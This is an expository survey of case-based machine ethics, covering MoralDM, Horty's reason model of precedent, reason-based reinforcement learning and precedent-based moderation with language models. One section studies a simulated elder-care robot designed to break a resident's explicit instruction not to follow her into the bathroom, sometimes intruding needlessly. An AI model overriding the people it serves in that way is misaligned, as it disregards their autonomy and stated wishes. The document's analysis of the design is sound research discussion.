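MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, makes decisions itself using both written rules and stored cases, whereas Truth-Teller and SIROCCO leave the decision to a person. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM as a model of how people decide moral dilemmas. The paper therefore counts an answer as correct when it matches what participants in a psychology experiment chose, so a correct answer could still be morally wrong.

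Psychologists had found that people refuse to trade certain values, such as human life, for any gain. These are known as sacred or protected values. When one is at stake, people pay less attention to numbers and tend to prefer doing nothing to an act that violates it.

One dilemma from that research concerns a convoy of food trucks on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Although redirecting the convoy would save more lives, participants tended not to redirect it.

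### A famine dilemma, step by step

A researcher first rewrites the story in simplified English, with short sentences and explicit causes. A language program parses the sentences, and the researcher picks a reading where one is ambiguous. The program then translates the story into predicate logic, a notation for the properties of things and the relations between them. The translation includes statements that "you" face a choice between an order and inaction, that inaction leads to the deaths of 1,000 people, and that the order saves them but causes 100 other deaths.

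When researchers encode a story by hand, as they did for Truth-Teller, they can choose the description that produces the right answer. Dehghani and colleagues call this risk tailorability and wanted to limit it.

MoralDM next checks whether any consequence matches its list of sacred values. "Person dying" is on the list, so this dilemma involves a sacred value. Dehghani's (2009) doctoral thesis on the program, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, prints all ten entries, including fish going extinct, forests being cleared, factory workers being laid off and an army operating in a nature reserve. Some of these correspond to particular test dilemmas, so the researchers' choices still influenced the results, even though a program did much of the translation.

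The program then adds up the consequences. The order saves 1,000 people and kills 100, which gives it a utility of 900, and inaction gets −900. A utilitarian program would stop there and send the convoy to the second camp. MoralDM first decides whether the difference is large enough to matter. It uses order-of-magnitude reasoning, a technique engineers developed for comparing quantities roughly. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, borrow the image of a coarse balance, which can weigh things with more or less precision. A number k sets the coarseness:

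- A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k × the larger of |A| and |B|.
- A and B are distant if |A − B| is greater than that.

An intermediate relation, "greater than", does not affect this dilemma. The program starts with k = 1 − |a| ÷ |b|, where a and b are the two quantities. It raises k if a sacred value is involved, which makes the comparison less sensitive to differences between the quantities, and lowers k if not. The size of this adjustment is (1 − k) ÷ k when k is at least ½, and k ÷ (1 − k) when k is smaller.

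In the published example, the program finds 900 and −900 to be close. That does not follow from the formulas, because the two numbers are 1,800 apart, too far to count as close even at the k of 1 that the example uses. The rules in the appendix to Dehghani's thesis appear to compare the 100 people harmed with the 1,000 saved. With those numbers, and ignoring the minus sign on the harm, the method does what its designers intended:

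Starting value: k = 1 − 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9

Adjustment: (1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11

With a sacred value: k ≈ 1.01, and 900 ≤ 1.01 × 1,000, so the numbers are close

Without one: k ≈ 0.79, and 900 > 0.79 × 1,000, so they are distant

The same gap of 900 people is negligible if life is sacred and large otherwise. But k is first calculated from the two quantities, so the size of the gap hardly matters. By the same arithmetic, 100 deaths and 100,000 lives saved would also count as close. The causal structure of a story can also change k, for instance when the harm is direct, but it makes no difference in this dilemma.

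A module of rules then chooses an option. It picks the one with the highest utility if no sacred value is involved, or if one is involved but the utilities differ by an order of magnitude. If a sacred value is involved and the utilities are close, it picks the option that does not violate the value. The famine dilemma is a case of this last kind, and the module recommends inaction. People die under every option, so it isn't obvious which one respects the value of life. The rule printed in the thesis settles this by returning the option that is an inaction.

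### Mapping the famine onto a factory

Meanwhile a second module looks for similar dilemmas that the program has already solved. It uses structure mapping, a psychological theory on which people draw analogies by matching relations between things more than the things themselves. In one stored dilemma, a government office supports a factory with 50 workers and could move the money to another factory with 500. The program had decided to leave the money where it was. The two stories correspond like this:

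| Famine | Factories |
|---|---|
| Redirect the convoy | Move the funds |
| 100 people in the first camp die | 50 workers lose their jobs |
| 1,000 people in the second camp live | 500 workers keep their jobs |
| Do nothing | Do nothing |

One story is about food trucks and the other about factory funds, but in both an act causes a smaller loss and prevents a larger one. The mapping software favours matches like this, where whole chains of cause and effect correspond. It then finds anything in the old case that has no counterpart in the new one and proposes it as an inference. The new case lacks a decision, so the program infers that "you" should do nothing.

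MoralDM accepts the inference only if the two cases are similar enough and their utilities have the same order-of-magnitude relation. In Dehghani's thesis, the minimum similarity score is 0.45, and the famine and factory cases score 0.474. Dehghani chose the minimum by trying values from 0.35 to 0.60, in steps of 0.05, on four dilemmas from the test set. With a minimum of 0.50, the program would have ignored the factory case. When several stored cases qualify, the program picks the choice that the most cases support and uses average similarity to break ties.

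If the rules and the analogies give the same answer, MoralDM uses it. If only one module has an answer, the program uses that one, and if neither does, it makes no decision. When the two disagree, the 2008 version always follows the rules. The version in the thesis follows the analogy instead if the precedent is very similar to the new case.

The program can then store its decision for later use. The first stored decisions have to come from the rules, because an empty library has no cases to draw analogies from. When the case module later handles situations that the rules do not cover, it is therefore partly extending decisions that came from the rules.

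### How well MoralDM matched people's answers

Dehghani and colleagues tested the program on dilemmas from two psychology studies. The numbers of correct answers were:

| | Dilemmas | Rules alone | Analogy alone | MoralDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Second test | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

In the first test, analogy failed once because the library was still empty, and twice because no stored case had a similar causal structure. In one of those two, a torpedo threatens six soldiers, and destroying it would kill three others. The agent acts on the threat itself in the torpedo dilemma, but redirects the help in the famine dilemma.

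In the second test, the cases filled gaps in the rules. The rules couldn't resolve a dilemma about Israeli settlements, because nothing in the program's knowledge marked Israeli land as sacred to Israelis. The analogy module found a dilemma about a nature preserve with a similar structure and used its answer. It resolved two more dilemmas in the same way. However, the language program couldn't translate eight of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand, which brought back the risk of tailoring.

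The score of 11 out of 12 may also be less impressive than it looks. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) tested a later version on only eight of the group's dilemmas because the right answer in the others was always to do nothing. If those others include the 12 used here, a program that always recommended inaction would have scored 12 out of 12.

A third experiment tested how the number of stored cases affected the analogy module. Dehghani and colleagues built a library from every possible selection of one to seven of the first eight dilemmas, 254 libraries in all, and tested the module on the dilemmas left out of each. With more cases, the module was right more often (the correlation with library size was 0.97) and failed to answer less often. The gain came from answering more dilemmas, since the share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, a change too small to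 be statistically significant. According to Blass and Forbus, accuracy peaked at 75%, which with seven stored cases would mean six right answers out of eight.

### Other cultures, other cases

Dehghani also put four of the dilemmas to 270 people in Iran. Two-thirds held human life sacred, but 79% of those people chose to redirect the convoy, and many said that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. MoralDM's rules predicted the opposite choice. After Dehghani added a rule for justified sacrifice, the program matched the Iranian answers to all four dilemmas. Because the rule came from the same survey, the match shows that the program can accommodate such a difference, but not that it could have predicted one.

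Stored cases were another way to represent culture. Every Iranian schoolchild reads about a farmer who finds a landslide on a railway line and risks his life to stop an approaching train. Dehghani gave people altered versions of this story and asked what the man should do. One version replaced the train with a bus and the landslide with an earthquake, but kept the relations between the story's elements the same. Another kept the train, but the farmer could gain fame and perhaps a cash prize for taking the risk, and he could also ask the station manager to reroute the train.

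Among Iranians, 83% chose the risky option in the first version and 56% in the second. Among Americans, who did not know the story, the figures were 46% and 37%. Familiarity with the story seems to have mattered mainly when its structure was intact.

With the original story in its library, MoralDM recommended self-sacrifice in the bus version. In the prize version, it rejected the analogy because it assigned the farmer's intention a different moral value. Its rules then selected the option that was best for the farmer himself. Dehghani counts this as a match because the program, like the participants, treated the two versions differently. But most of the Iranians still chose the risky option in the prize version, so the program's answer was wrong by the majority standard used in the earlier tests.

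### From stored cases to generalizations

The original program compares each new dilemma with every stored one, which would take too long with a large library. It can also match cases that are only superficially similar. Blass and Forbus give the example of two stories about a bomb that will kill nine people in a restaurant. In one, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could throw a guest onto the bomb, which would kill only that guest. Most people accept the first action and reject the second. Philosophers often explain this by the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids using harm as the means. A program that picks the most similar case will match the two bomb stories with each other and get both wrong.

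Blass and Forbus had the program merge similar cases into generalizations. Each fact in a generalization has a probability equal to the share of the merged cases in which it was true, and the program ignores facts below a cutoff. If it merges the patio story with one about a runaway trolley, the bomb and the trolley each get a probability of one half, while the fact that the harm was a side effect keeps a probability of one. The program also retrieves cases in two stages, as SIROCCO does, and rejects any analogy that implies something contrary to the known facts of the new case.

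They tested this on eight dilemmas, made up of four pairs that are easy to confuse, like the bomb stories. For each dilemma, they used every possible selection of the other seven as the library. Generalizations did as well as comparing the dilemma with every case. With libraries of five to seven cases, generalizations did better than individual cases, and with seven they were right every time. The program also needed fewer attempts to find a usable match when it used generalizations.

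Because it checked for false implications, this version could fail to answer but could not answer wrongly in the test. That is a clear improvement on an error rate of 18% to 25%, but the comparison is less exact than it appears because the two tests may not have used the same dilemmas. Blass and Forbus say the original program had faced the same eight. However, the 2008 paper reports that participants chose the option with lower utility in all of its dilemmas, whereas people accept throwing the bomb onto the patio, which saves more lives.

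Hand-written rules also handled the hardest part, determining whether each harm was a means or a side effect, before the program drew any analogies. The program learned from cases that this distinction mattered, but not how to recognize it in a story. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary.

### A robot outside the bathroom door

MoralDM uses cases mostly where its rules give no answer, whereas Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin use them to challenge a rule that does apply. They base their approach on pro-social rule breaking, in which a person breaks a rule at work to help somebody. A nurse might let a relative stay past visiting hours with a dying patient. The management researcher Elizabeth Morrison studied this behavior in 2006, and *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) proposed it as a way to make AI behave more ethically.

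Ramanayake and Nallur's *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* applies the idea to a simulated robot that follows an elderly resident around the house and records daily activities. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Bathroom visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. The robot can't see through walls. When the resident has been inside for more than 15 minutes, it has to choose between staying outside, going in and going to its charger.

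At each step, the robot's basic software proposes possible moves and an ethical layer judges them. One module checks the moves against three rules:

- Do not enter a room that the resident has put off limits until the resident lifts the ban.
- Move away when told to.
- Do not go to the charger while the battery is above 25%.

Another module scores each move for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing and for the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. The final module can recommend a move that the rules forbid. It uses stored expert opinions on earlier situations, along with the robot's "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10. In the experiment, wellbeing had a priority of 9, and autonomy and availability had 3 each.

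A stored case combines what the robot perceived, the scores for the three values and a possible move. It also records whether an expert found that move acceptable, and with what intention. An experienced elder-care practitioner validated the collection. To judge a new situation, the program takes a weighted vote among the three nearest cases. Each case's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the new situation, capped at 5 for any case within 0.2.

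Suppose the nearest case is at a distance of 0.1 and supports going in, while the other two, at 0.5 and 0.8, oppose it. The vote is 5 against 2 + 1.25, so the store supports going in. This kind of similarity is much simpler than MoralDM's because it compares measurements such as time and battery level, not who is doing what to whom.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that only followed the three rules and one that only maximized a utilitarian total of the scores. They measured time in steps of 30 seconds, and the count evidently begins before the resident reaches the bathroom. In four of their five runs, the robots behaved as follows:

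| | Rules only | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal visit, 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Long visit, 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| History of emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

When the resident never came out, the rule-bending robot went in nearly two hours before the utilitarian one, and the robot that only had rules never went in. In the long visit, nothing was wrong, so the rule-bending robot intruded for no benefit. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge this and attribute it to the robot's limited view. Such intrusions could be common, because the robot went in about 15 minutes after the door closed, one standard deviation above the average visit length. If the lengths of visits follow a normal distribution,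 about one in six would last that long.

In the fifth run the battery was nearly empty. The utilitarian robot left for the charger at once. The rule-bending robot waited until step 26, recharged, and went to look for the resident at step 47.

The comparison makes the rule-bending robot look somewhat better than it should. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately left the rules incomplete, since real rules never cover everything, but a fourth rule about unusually long visits would have sent the robot in at about the same time. The utilitarian robot's long delay comes from the scores its designers chose. Going in scores −0.7 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, a total of 0. Staying out scores 1 for obedience plus a wellbeing score that falls towards −1 but never reaches it. Staying out therefore always scores at least slightly higher, and presumably the robot moved only when the two totals were practically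 equal. If disobeying scored −0.5, the same formulas would send the robot in after about 33 minutes.

The runs also do not isolate what the case store contributed. The robot with only rules lacked the case store, the value scores and the character settings, so any of the three could explain the difference. A test like McLaren's of SIROCCO, which removed one component and kept the rest, would have been more informative.

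A later version, inspired by virtue ethics, centres on the robot's character settings. The reasoning is that no single robot can suit the ethical needs of every home or institution, and building a custom robot for each is hard. Whoever deploys the robot can tune its character, and in the simulation this changed how it treated the resident. Ethicists also reviewed its responses for shortcomings. A home that values privacy can choose a more reserved robot, but the same file of expert opinions can then lead to different conduct, depending on who sets the priorities.

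### When no stored case is close

MoralDM's analogy module gives no answer if every stored case falls below the minimum similarity. The program then uses only its rules, and if they give no answer either, it makes no decision. The minimum prevents far-fetched comparisons, but the result then depends on the rules, which in the farmer's story served his own interests.

The published description of the robot's case store gives no such minimum. The three nearest cases always vote, however distant they are. Three cases at distances of 4, 5 and 5 have weights of only 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2, but the majority among them still produces a recommendation, and the voting rule does not mark it as weaker than one based on near-identical cases. The remaining safeguard is the final module, which can reject the recommendation. It did so in the run with the low battery, when the store recommended charging from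 step 13 onwards.

It would be easy to require a minimum similarity to a stored case, so that the robot fell back on its rules in unfamiliar situations. Those rules, however, kept the robot outside indefinitely in the run where the resident never came out. An unfamiliar situation is a good reason to ask a person, but the simulated robot had no way to call one.

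## The logic of precedent: when past decisions bind a new one

The elder-care robot that Ramanayake and Nallur simulated makes every decision by a vote of its three nearest cases, however little they resemble the new situation. In common-law countries, by contrast, an earlier decision binds judges in some later cases but leaves them free in others, and legal theorists have long tried to define the boundary. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has developed a logic that offers an answer. Horty and Ilaria Canavotto, also at Maryland, proposed in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) that machines could learn norms in the same way, one decision at a time.

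### From rules to reasons

Perhaps a decision lays down a rule that later judges must apply. In *The Logic of Precedent*, a book about how precedents constrain judges but still leave them some freedom, Horty (2025) tests this idea with the example of a family. Two parents, Jo and Jack, have agreed to respect each other's decisions. One evening nine-year-old Emma, who has done her homework but not finished her dinner, asks to stay up and watch television. Jo agrees, because Emma is nine. The next evening Max, who is twelve and has finished neither his homework nor his dinner, asks Jack for the same thing.

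If Jo created the rule that children of nine or over may stay up, Jack has to say yes. Many legal theorists would instead let him distinguish the two cases by pointing to the homework and narrowing the rule to children of nine or over who have no homework left. This seems closer to how courts work, but it raises the question of how a rule constrains judges if they can rewrite it whenever they dislike the result.

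The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered that judges may change a rule only under two conditions:

- The change only adds restrictions to the old rule.
- The new rule still supports the original outcome in the case that introduced the rule, and in any later case that relied on it.

Jack's change meets both. He could not have limited the rule to children who finish their dinner, because Emma hadn't finished hers.

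Horty replaces rules with reasons to explain why a judge should respect these limits even when she sees a better way to improve a rule. In this "reason model", Jo's decision ranked Emma's age as a stronger reason than her unfinished dinner. Jack has to respect that ranking, but nobody has yet ranked a child's age against unfinished homework. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent, and argues that courts are best understood as building up a shared ranking of reasons.

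### The reason model and the injured patient

Suppose the care robot finds that a patient has an injury, and the patient asks it to tell nobody. The robot has to decide whether to tell the patient's daughter. The reason model uses these definitions:

- A factor is a feature that always counts for the same side. The injury counts for telling the daughter, and the request counts against it.
- A reason is a set of one or more factors that count for the same side.
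- A decided case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason the judge gave for the outcome.
- A decision creates a priority order. It ranks the judge's reason, and any larger reason that includes it, above every reason for the other side that was present in the case.
- A set of cases is inconsistent if, for some reasons A and B, one decision ranks A above B and another ranks B above A.

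The constraint on judges follows from these definitions: a new decision must not make a consistent set of cases inconsistent.

Here is a past decision by an ethics committee, with two new cases:

| | For telling | Against telling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past case | Injury | Request | Tell, because of the injury |
| New case with falls | Injury, repeated falls | Request | The robot must tell |
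| New case with pressure | Injury | Request, pressure | The robot may do either |

The past decision puts one ranking on file:

request < injury

If the robot stayed silent in the case with repeated falls and cited the request, it would rank the request above every reason for telling the daughter, including the injury on its own. The file would then contain both request < injury and injury < request, which contradict each other, so the robot has to tell her. This is a fortiori reasoning. If an injury was enough before, an injury and repeated falls are certainly enough now.

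In the case with pressure, the daughter has used earlier reports to push the patient to give up her home. If the robot stays silent because of the request and the pressure together, it adds this ranking:

injury < {request, pressure}

No past decision contradicts it, because the committee compared the injury only with the request. The robot may therefore distinguish the past case and stay silent, or it may tell the daughter, which would rank the injury above the request and the pressure combined. Either decision will constrain it in later cases. It may not stay silent and cite the request alone, so the precedent limits the reasons it can give even though the outcome is open.

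The simpler a fortiori model, also called the result model, ignores the judge's reason. A precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has every factor that favoured that side and no additional factor against it. Suppose the patient in the past case also lived alone, but the committee cited only the injury. A later patient has the same injury and makes the same request, but lives with her husband. Under the a fortiori model, the robot is free to decide either way, because one factor for telling is missing. The reason model still requires it to tell, because the committee treated the injury as sufficient. Under that model, a decision therefore governs more later cases when the judge cites fewer factors.

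### Machines that learn from decisions

Designers of moral machines usually have to choose between writing norms by hand, which requires foreseeing every exception, and training a program on examples, which makes it hard to know what it has learned. In Canavotto and Horty's hybrid approach, people supply decisions and the machine stores them as an explicit ranking of reasons. Several people can contribute, and anyone who questions a ranking can trace it to the decision behind it. In a talk with the same title, Canavotto (2023) discussed applying the method to a robot childminder.

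*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and anyone who falls into the river drowns unless the agent pulls them out. The agent starts without moral rules. When it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent adds the rule that it should rescue people who are drowning.

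In the harder case, somebody is drowning and another person blocks the bridge, so the agent would have to push the person on the bridge into the water to reach the one who is drowning. Until the agent has ranked the duties of rescuing and waiting, it picks one at random. If it waits and the judge objects, it ranks rescuing above waiting from then on, and a filter removes actions that conflict with the duty it has derived.

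This agent ranks single rules, whereas the reason model ranks sets of factors. The agent therefore can't learn that two considerations together outweigh a third that outweighs each of them alone, unless someone gives the combination its own label. For example, the request and the pressure might together outweigh the injury even if neither does alone.

Dargasz (2025) built a first version and reports in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that the agent learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the agent recovered norms that somebody had already written down. The tests show that the learning mechanism works, but they do not show that people could use it to teach norms that nobody had formalized.

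Past decisions can also be used to estimate how much each reason weighs. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, do this with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions through repeated variation and selection. An action is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. Suppose the injury weighs 3, and the request and the pressure weigh 2 each. These weights fit the committee's decision, and in the case with pressure they favour silence by 4 to 3, where the reason model leaves the matter open. But a single past case can't show which weights are right. The committee's decision fits equally well if the pressure weighs only 0.5, and then the robot should tell the daughter.

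### When an early decision was wrong

Suppose the injury in the past case was a grazed elbow, and the committee was wrong to tell the daughter. The robot must now report every graze, whatever the patient wants, unless the new case contains a further factor against telling. Raz's conditions also preserve the mistake, because a narrowed rule must still produce the original outcome. As long as the file stays consistent, new decisions can add rankings but never remove them, so the robot's freedom can only shrink. The order of cases also matters, because the opposite ranking would be on file if a committee that cared more about privacy had heard the case first.

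Formal models can include the ways courts get rid of bad precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) considers the rank of each court and the date of each decision. It discards a decision made *per incuriam*, meaning that the court ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. A care organization could similarly let a regional ethics board correct a single home's committee. However, rank and date do not resolve every conflict between precedents. The committee that got the grazed elbow wrong did not ignore a binding precedent, so somebody with authority has to overrule its decision.

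Under the reason model, a judge who distinguishes a precedent respects the existing ranking of reasons, while one who overrules it contradicts that ranking. A program can check which of these a proposed decision would do, and ask an authorized person before overruling a precedent. Horty's book also describes softer precedents, which persuade a judge without binding absolutely, and uses them to explain overruling.

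Horty's broader defence of precedent is that it lets people with different values build a common ranking of reasons. He considers this a sensible way to combine their values, though not the only one. The argument works well for a family or a care home, where people need to know what the robot will do and no one person's values should settle everything. It is much less convincing when an early decision was a serious mistake, because wronging one patient does not justify wronging another.

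### When judges disagree

The basic constraint assumes that past decisions are consistent, but when there are several judges they often won't be. Suppose one committee told a daughter about an injury despite both a request and pressure. Another committee stayed silent about an injury and repeated falls when there was only a request. The case for telling was stronger for the second patient, so the two decisions are inconsistent. Now a patient has an injury and makes a request, with no falls and no pressure. The robot should tell according to the first decision, because this case has less against telling, but stay silent according to the second, because this case has less in favour of telling.

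Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, generalizes the reason model to cover such files, following a suggestion by Horty. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, adapt this work to the a fortiori model, because real records often lack the judge's reasons. Their strictest version gives a verdict only if all the applicable precedents agree, so it gives none here. Another takes a majority vote, so telling would win two to one if a third committee had decided exactly as the first did.

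A majority vote treats all precedents as equally trustworthy. Morello and Ciabattoni's Bayesian version estimates how reliable each one is from how often other decisions have respected or violated the a fortiori constraint it creates. If every level of reliability is equally likely at the outset, a precedent with r respected and v violated comparisons has this average estimated reliability:

(r + 1) ÷ (r + v + 2)

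A precedent that other decisions respected eight times and violated twice has a Bayesian estimate of 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. One with a single respected comparison and no violations gets 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. By simple percentages, the second would look better, at 100% against 80%. The Bayesian estimate favours the longer record because one success is weak evidence. It still measures only agreement among judges, so a mistake they all repeat will look reliable.

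Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future work. In their published algorithm, two judges with opposite views could make the agent rank rescuing above waiting and also waiting above rescuing. To avoid this, they planned to start with an automated judge that never contradicts itself.

### Who chooses the factors

Some disagreements come from how the cases are described. Morello and Ciabattoni found an example in a collection of American court cases about drug searches of cars. One factor records that the contents of a vehicle suggested drugs. In some cases this factor alone was enough for the government to win, while in others the government lost even with this factor and several more in its favour. The case texts showed that the factor stood for something like a strong smell of marijuana or visible white powder in the cases the government won, and for weaker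 signs, such as a faint odour, in those it lost. Splitting the factor in two would probably remove the inconsistency.

The factor "injury" has the same problem, since it covers both a grazed elbow and a broken hip. Designers can split it into narrower factors or record the injury's severity. Horty's book extends the reason model to features that come in degrees, though this requires a more refined ranking of reasons.

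In *Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) let precedents govern the descriptions too. Some precedents settle which set of factors prevails, while others constrain which facts count as a factor. If a committee has held that a graze is not an injury, the robot must follow that ruling. This answers part of the objection, because people can now inspect and argue about the judgment on grazes. But someone still has to decide which facts the robot records.

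By definition, each factor always favours the same side, which also rules out strict particularism. A designer could allow for a patient whose hearing aids are out by narrowing the factor to silence from a patient who can hear, but only after noticing the problem.

### Cases that no precedent settles

A large set of factors makes precedents easy to avoid. Researchers who model American trade-secret law commonly use 26 factors, which can combine in 2²⁶ (about 67 million) ways. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that under the a fortiori model, a judge can therefore almost always find a factor that distinguishes the new case from a precedent. The reason model reduces this problem but is far from solving it.

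The proposed remedy is to divide each case into issues and apply precedents to one issue at a time. Many issues depend on only two considerations, which can combine in four ways. Fewer than 150 precedents would then settle every possible case, even on the a fortiori model.

With 12 factors, the care robot could face 4,096 combinations. If the factors divided into three issues of four factors each, there would be 16 combinations per issue, or 48 in total, plus eight ways to combine the answers. This reduction depends on the issues being separate. For example, a patient's request might deserve less weight when her injury has left her confused, and a precedent about the request alone would not account for her confusion.

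Researchers also disagree about whether intermediate factors, which lie between basic factors and the main issues, have a role in precedential constraint. Bench-Capon argues that they do not, while Canavotto and Horty defend them in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. For a care robot, missed meals and unwashed clothes might both support the intermediate factor "self-neglect".

The model leaves some cases open partly on purpose, to preserve a judge's freedom. These open cases limit what a robot can do alone at night, but a robot using the model can at least detect that no precedent settles its case and refer the question to a person, if one is available.

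### Turning cases into rules and rules into cases

Precedential constraint is exact enough for a program to check. In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken gives simple tests that compare the factors of a precedent with those of a new case to determine whether the precedent forces a decision in the new case.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) translates whole files of cases into logic using classifiers, functions that assign an outcome to every possible combination of factors. Each past case becomes a formula about a classifier, and a theorem establishes that the file is consistent exactly when some classifier of the right kind makes all the formulas true. A new decision meets the constraint of precedent exactly when its formula can be true along with the others. Software that checks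 logical formulas could therefore audit an ethics committee's file. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) extends this approach to a version of the reason model with explicit rules and a hierarchy of factors.

Translation in the other direction starts from ranked rules. Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024), in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, use three rules for drivers, from least to most important:

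- Don't overtake.
- If the other car appears obstructed, overtake it.
- If the other car is in a danger zone, don't overtake it.

To explain a verdict, their method works out what the rules require at each stage of a driver's knowledge. With no information, the driver should stay behind the other car. If the driver learns that the other car is obstructed, the driver should overtake. If the driver then learns that the other car is also in a danger zone, the driver should stay behind. These stages resemble a short series of cases, each of which distinguishes the one before by adding a fact. They took this structure from an earlier method for arguing with precedents.

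This makes it hard to treat logic and case-based reasoning as rivals. McLaren objected that abstract principles are too vague for formal deduction. In the reason model, people deal with that vagueness when they describe and decide cases, and deduction applies only to the resulting factors and rankings. The model has definitions and theorems like any other logic, but its norms come from decisions, whereas in most logic-based systems in machine ethics they come from a designer's list.

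Researchers are working to automate more of the process. *Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) takes a step towards a version for AI systems that acquire norms automatically. A project led by Ciabattoni, Horty and the computer scientist Cristinel Mateis, which runs until November 2028, combines both sources of norms. The team plans to translate long written codes into symbolic form automatically, with language models among its tools, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions, according to *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, a page from WWTF, the Viennese fund that funds the project.

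## Case law grounding: precedents for language models and moderators

The reason model can determine whether a precedent binds a new case only after somebody has described both cases as lists of factors. SIROCCO needed people to translate every opinion into a formal language. Language models can compare two situations described in ordinary prose, so a program can draw on thousands of past decisions that nobody has encoded. Much of the new work concerns content moderation, where the archives are large and moderators often can't put their standards fully into words.

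Online communities publish rules for their members, and some AI companies write principles for their chatbots. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) call both kinds of document "constitutions". Two careful moderators may interpret a rule like "be civil" differently, so Chen and Zhang propose guiding such decisions with precedents. Their method, case law grounding, is to retrieve past cases that resemble the new one, select those that apply, and derive a decision from them.

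### Retrieving cases by the distance between texts

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its training leads it to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, even when they share few words. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings are very long, but the arithmetic is the same with two numbers. These values are invented:

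| Comment | Embedding | Similarity to the new comment |
|---|---|---|
| New: "Join our game server for free coins" | (4, 3) | |
| Old: "Come and play on my server tonight" | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Old: "That ending made me cry" | (4, −3) | 0.28 |

The program ranks the stored comments by similarity and returns the closest ones, so nobody has to choose factors in advance. But the similarity measure mixes morally relevant features with topic and wording. A case where a client tells an engineer to hide a cracked beam would probably rank close to one where an engineer tells a client to hide it, although structural mapping would separate the two. Chen and Zhang therefore treat the 15 closest cases only as candidates.

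### Selecting precedents and counting their votes

A reviewer, either a person or a language model, marks each candidate case as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applicable if a critical feature differs. The language model receives one past comment at a time, along with the moderator's decision, and outputs "relevant" or "not relevant". It keeps no memory of the other comparisons.

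The method then decides by majority vote among the precedents the reviewer kept. For example, if the reviewer keeps four of the 15 candidates, and moderators removed three of those comments and left one up, the method removes the new comment. In a tie, it follows the closest precedent. If the reviewer rejects all 15, the method treats the result as a tie with no votes on either side, so it follows the closest candidate even though the reviewer rejected it. The elder-care robot's case store had a similar weakness.

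Chen and Zhang call these precedents binding because the reviewer cannot override the vote. But the precedents constrain the reviewer much less than they would in Horty's model, where a judge who departs from a precedent needs a reason that contradicts no earlier ranking. Chen and Zhang's reviewer can drop an inconvenient case without explanation, and two reviewers with the same 15 candidate cases can reach opposite decisions.

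### Precedents against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In the moderation task, reviewers decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly). A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done.

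In the toxicity task, reviewers rated social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was a particular group's average rating of the post, rounded to a whole number. People in one group had seen toxic posts but had never been the target of one, while people in the other group had been targets.

The participants were 35 people who frequented the Reddit communities and 60 people from the two population groups. Each judged a batch of ten items, with either the retrieved cases or a list of written guidelines beside them. Chen and Zhang also gave both tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that is now several generations old. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines:

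| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

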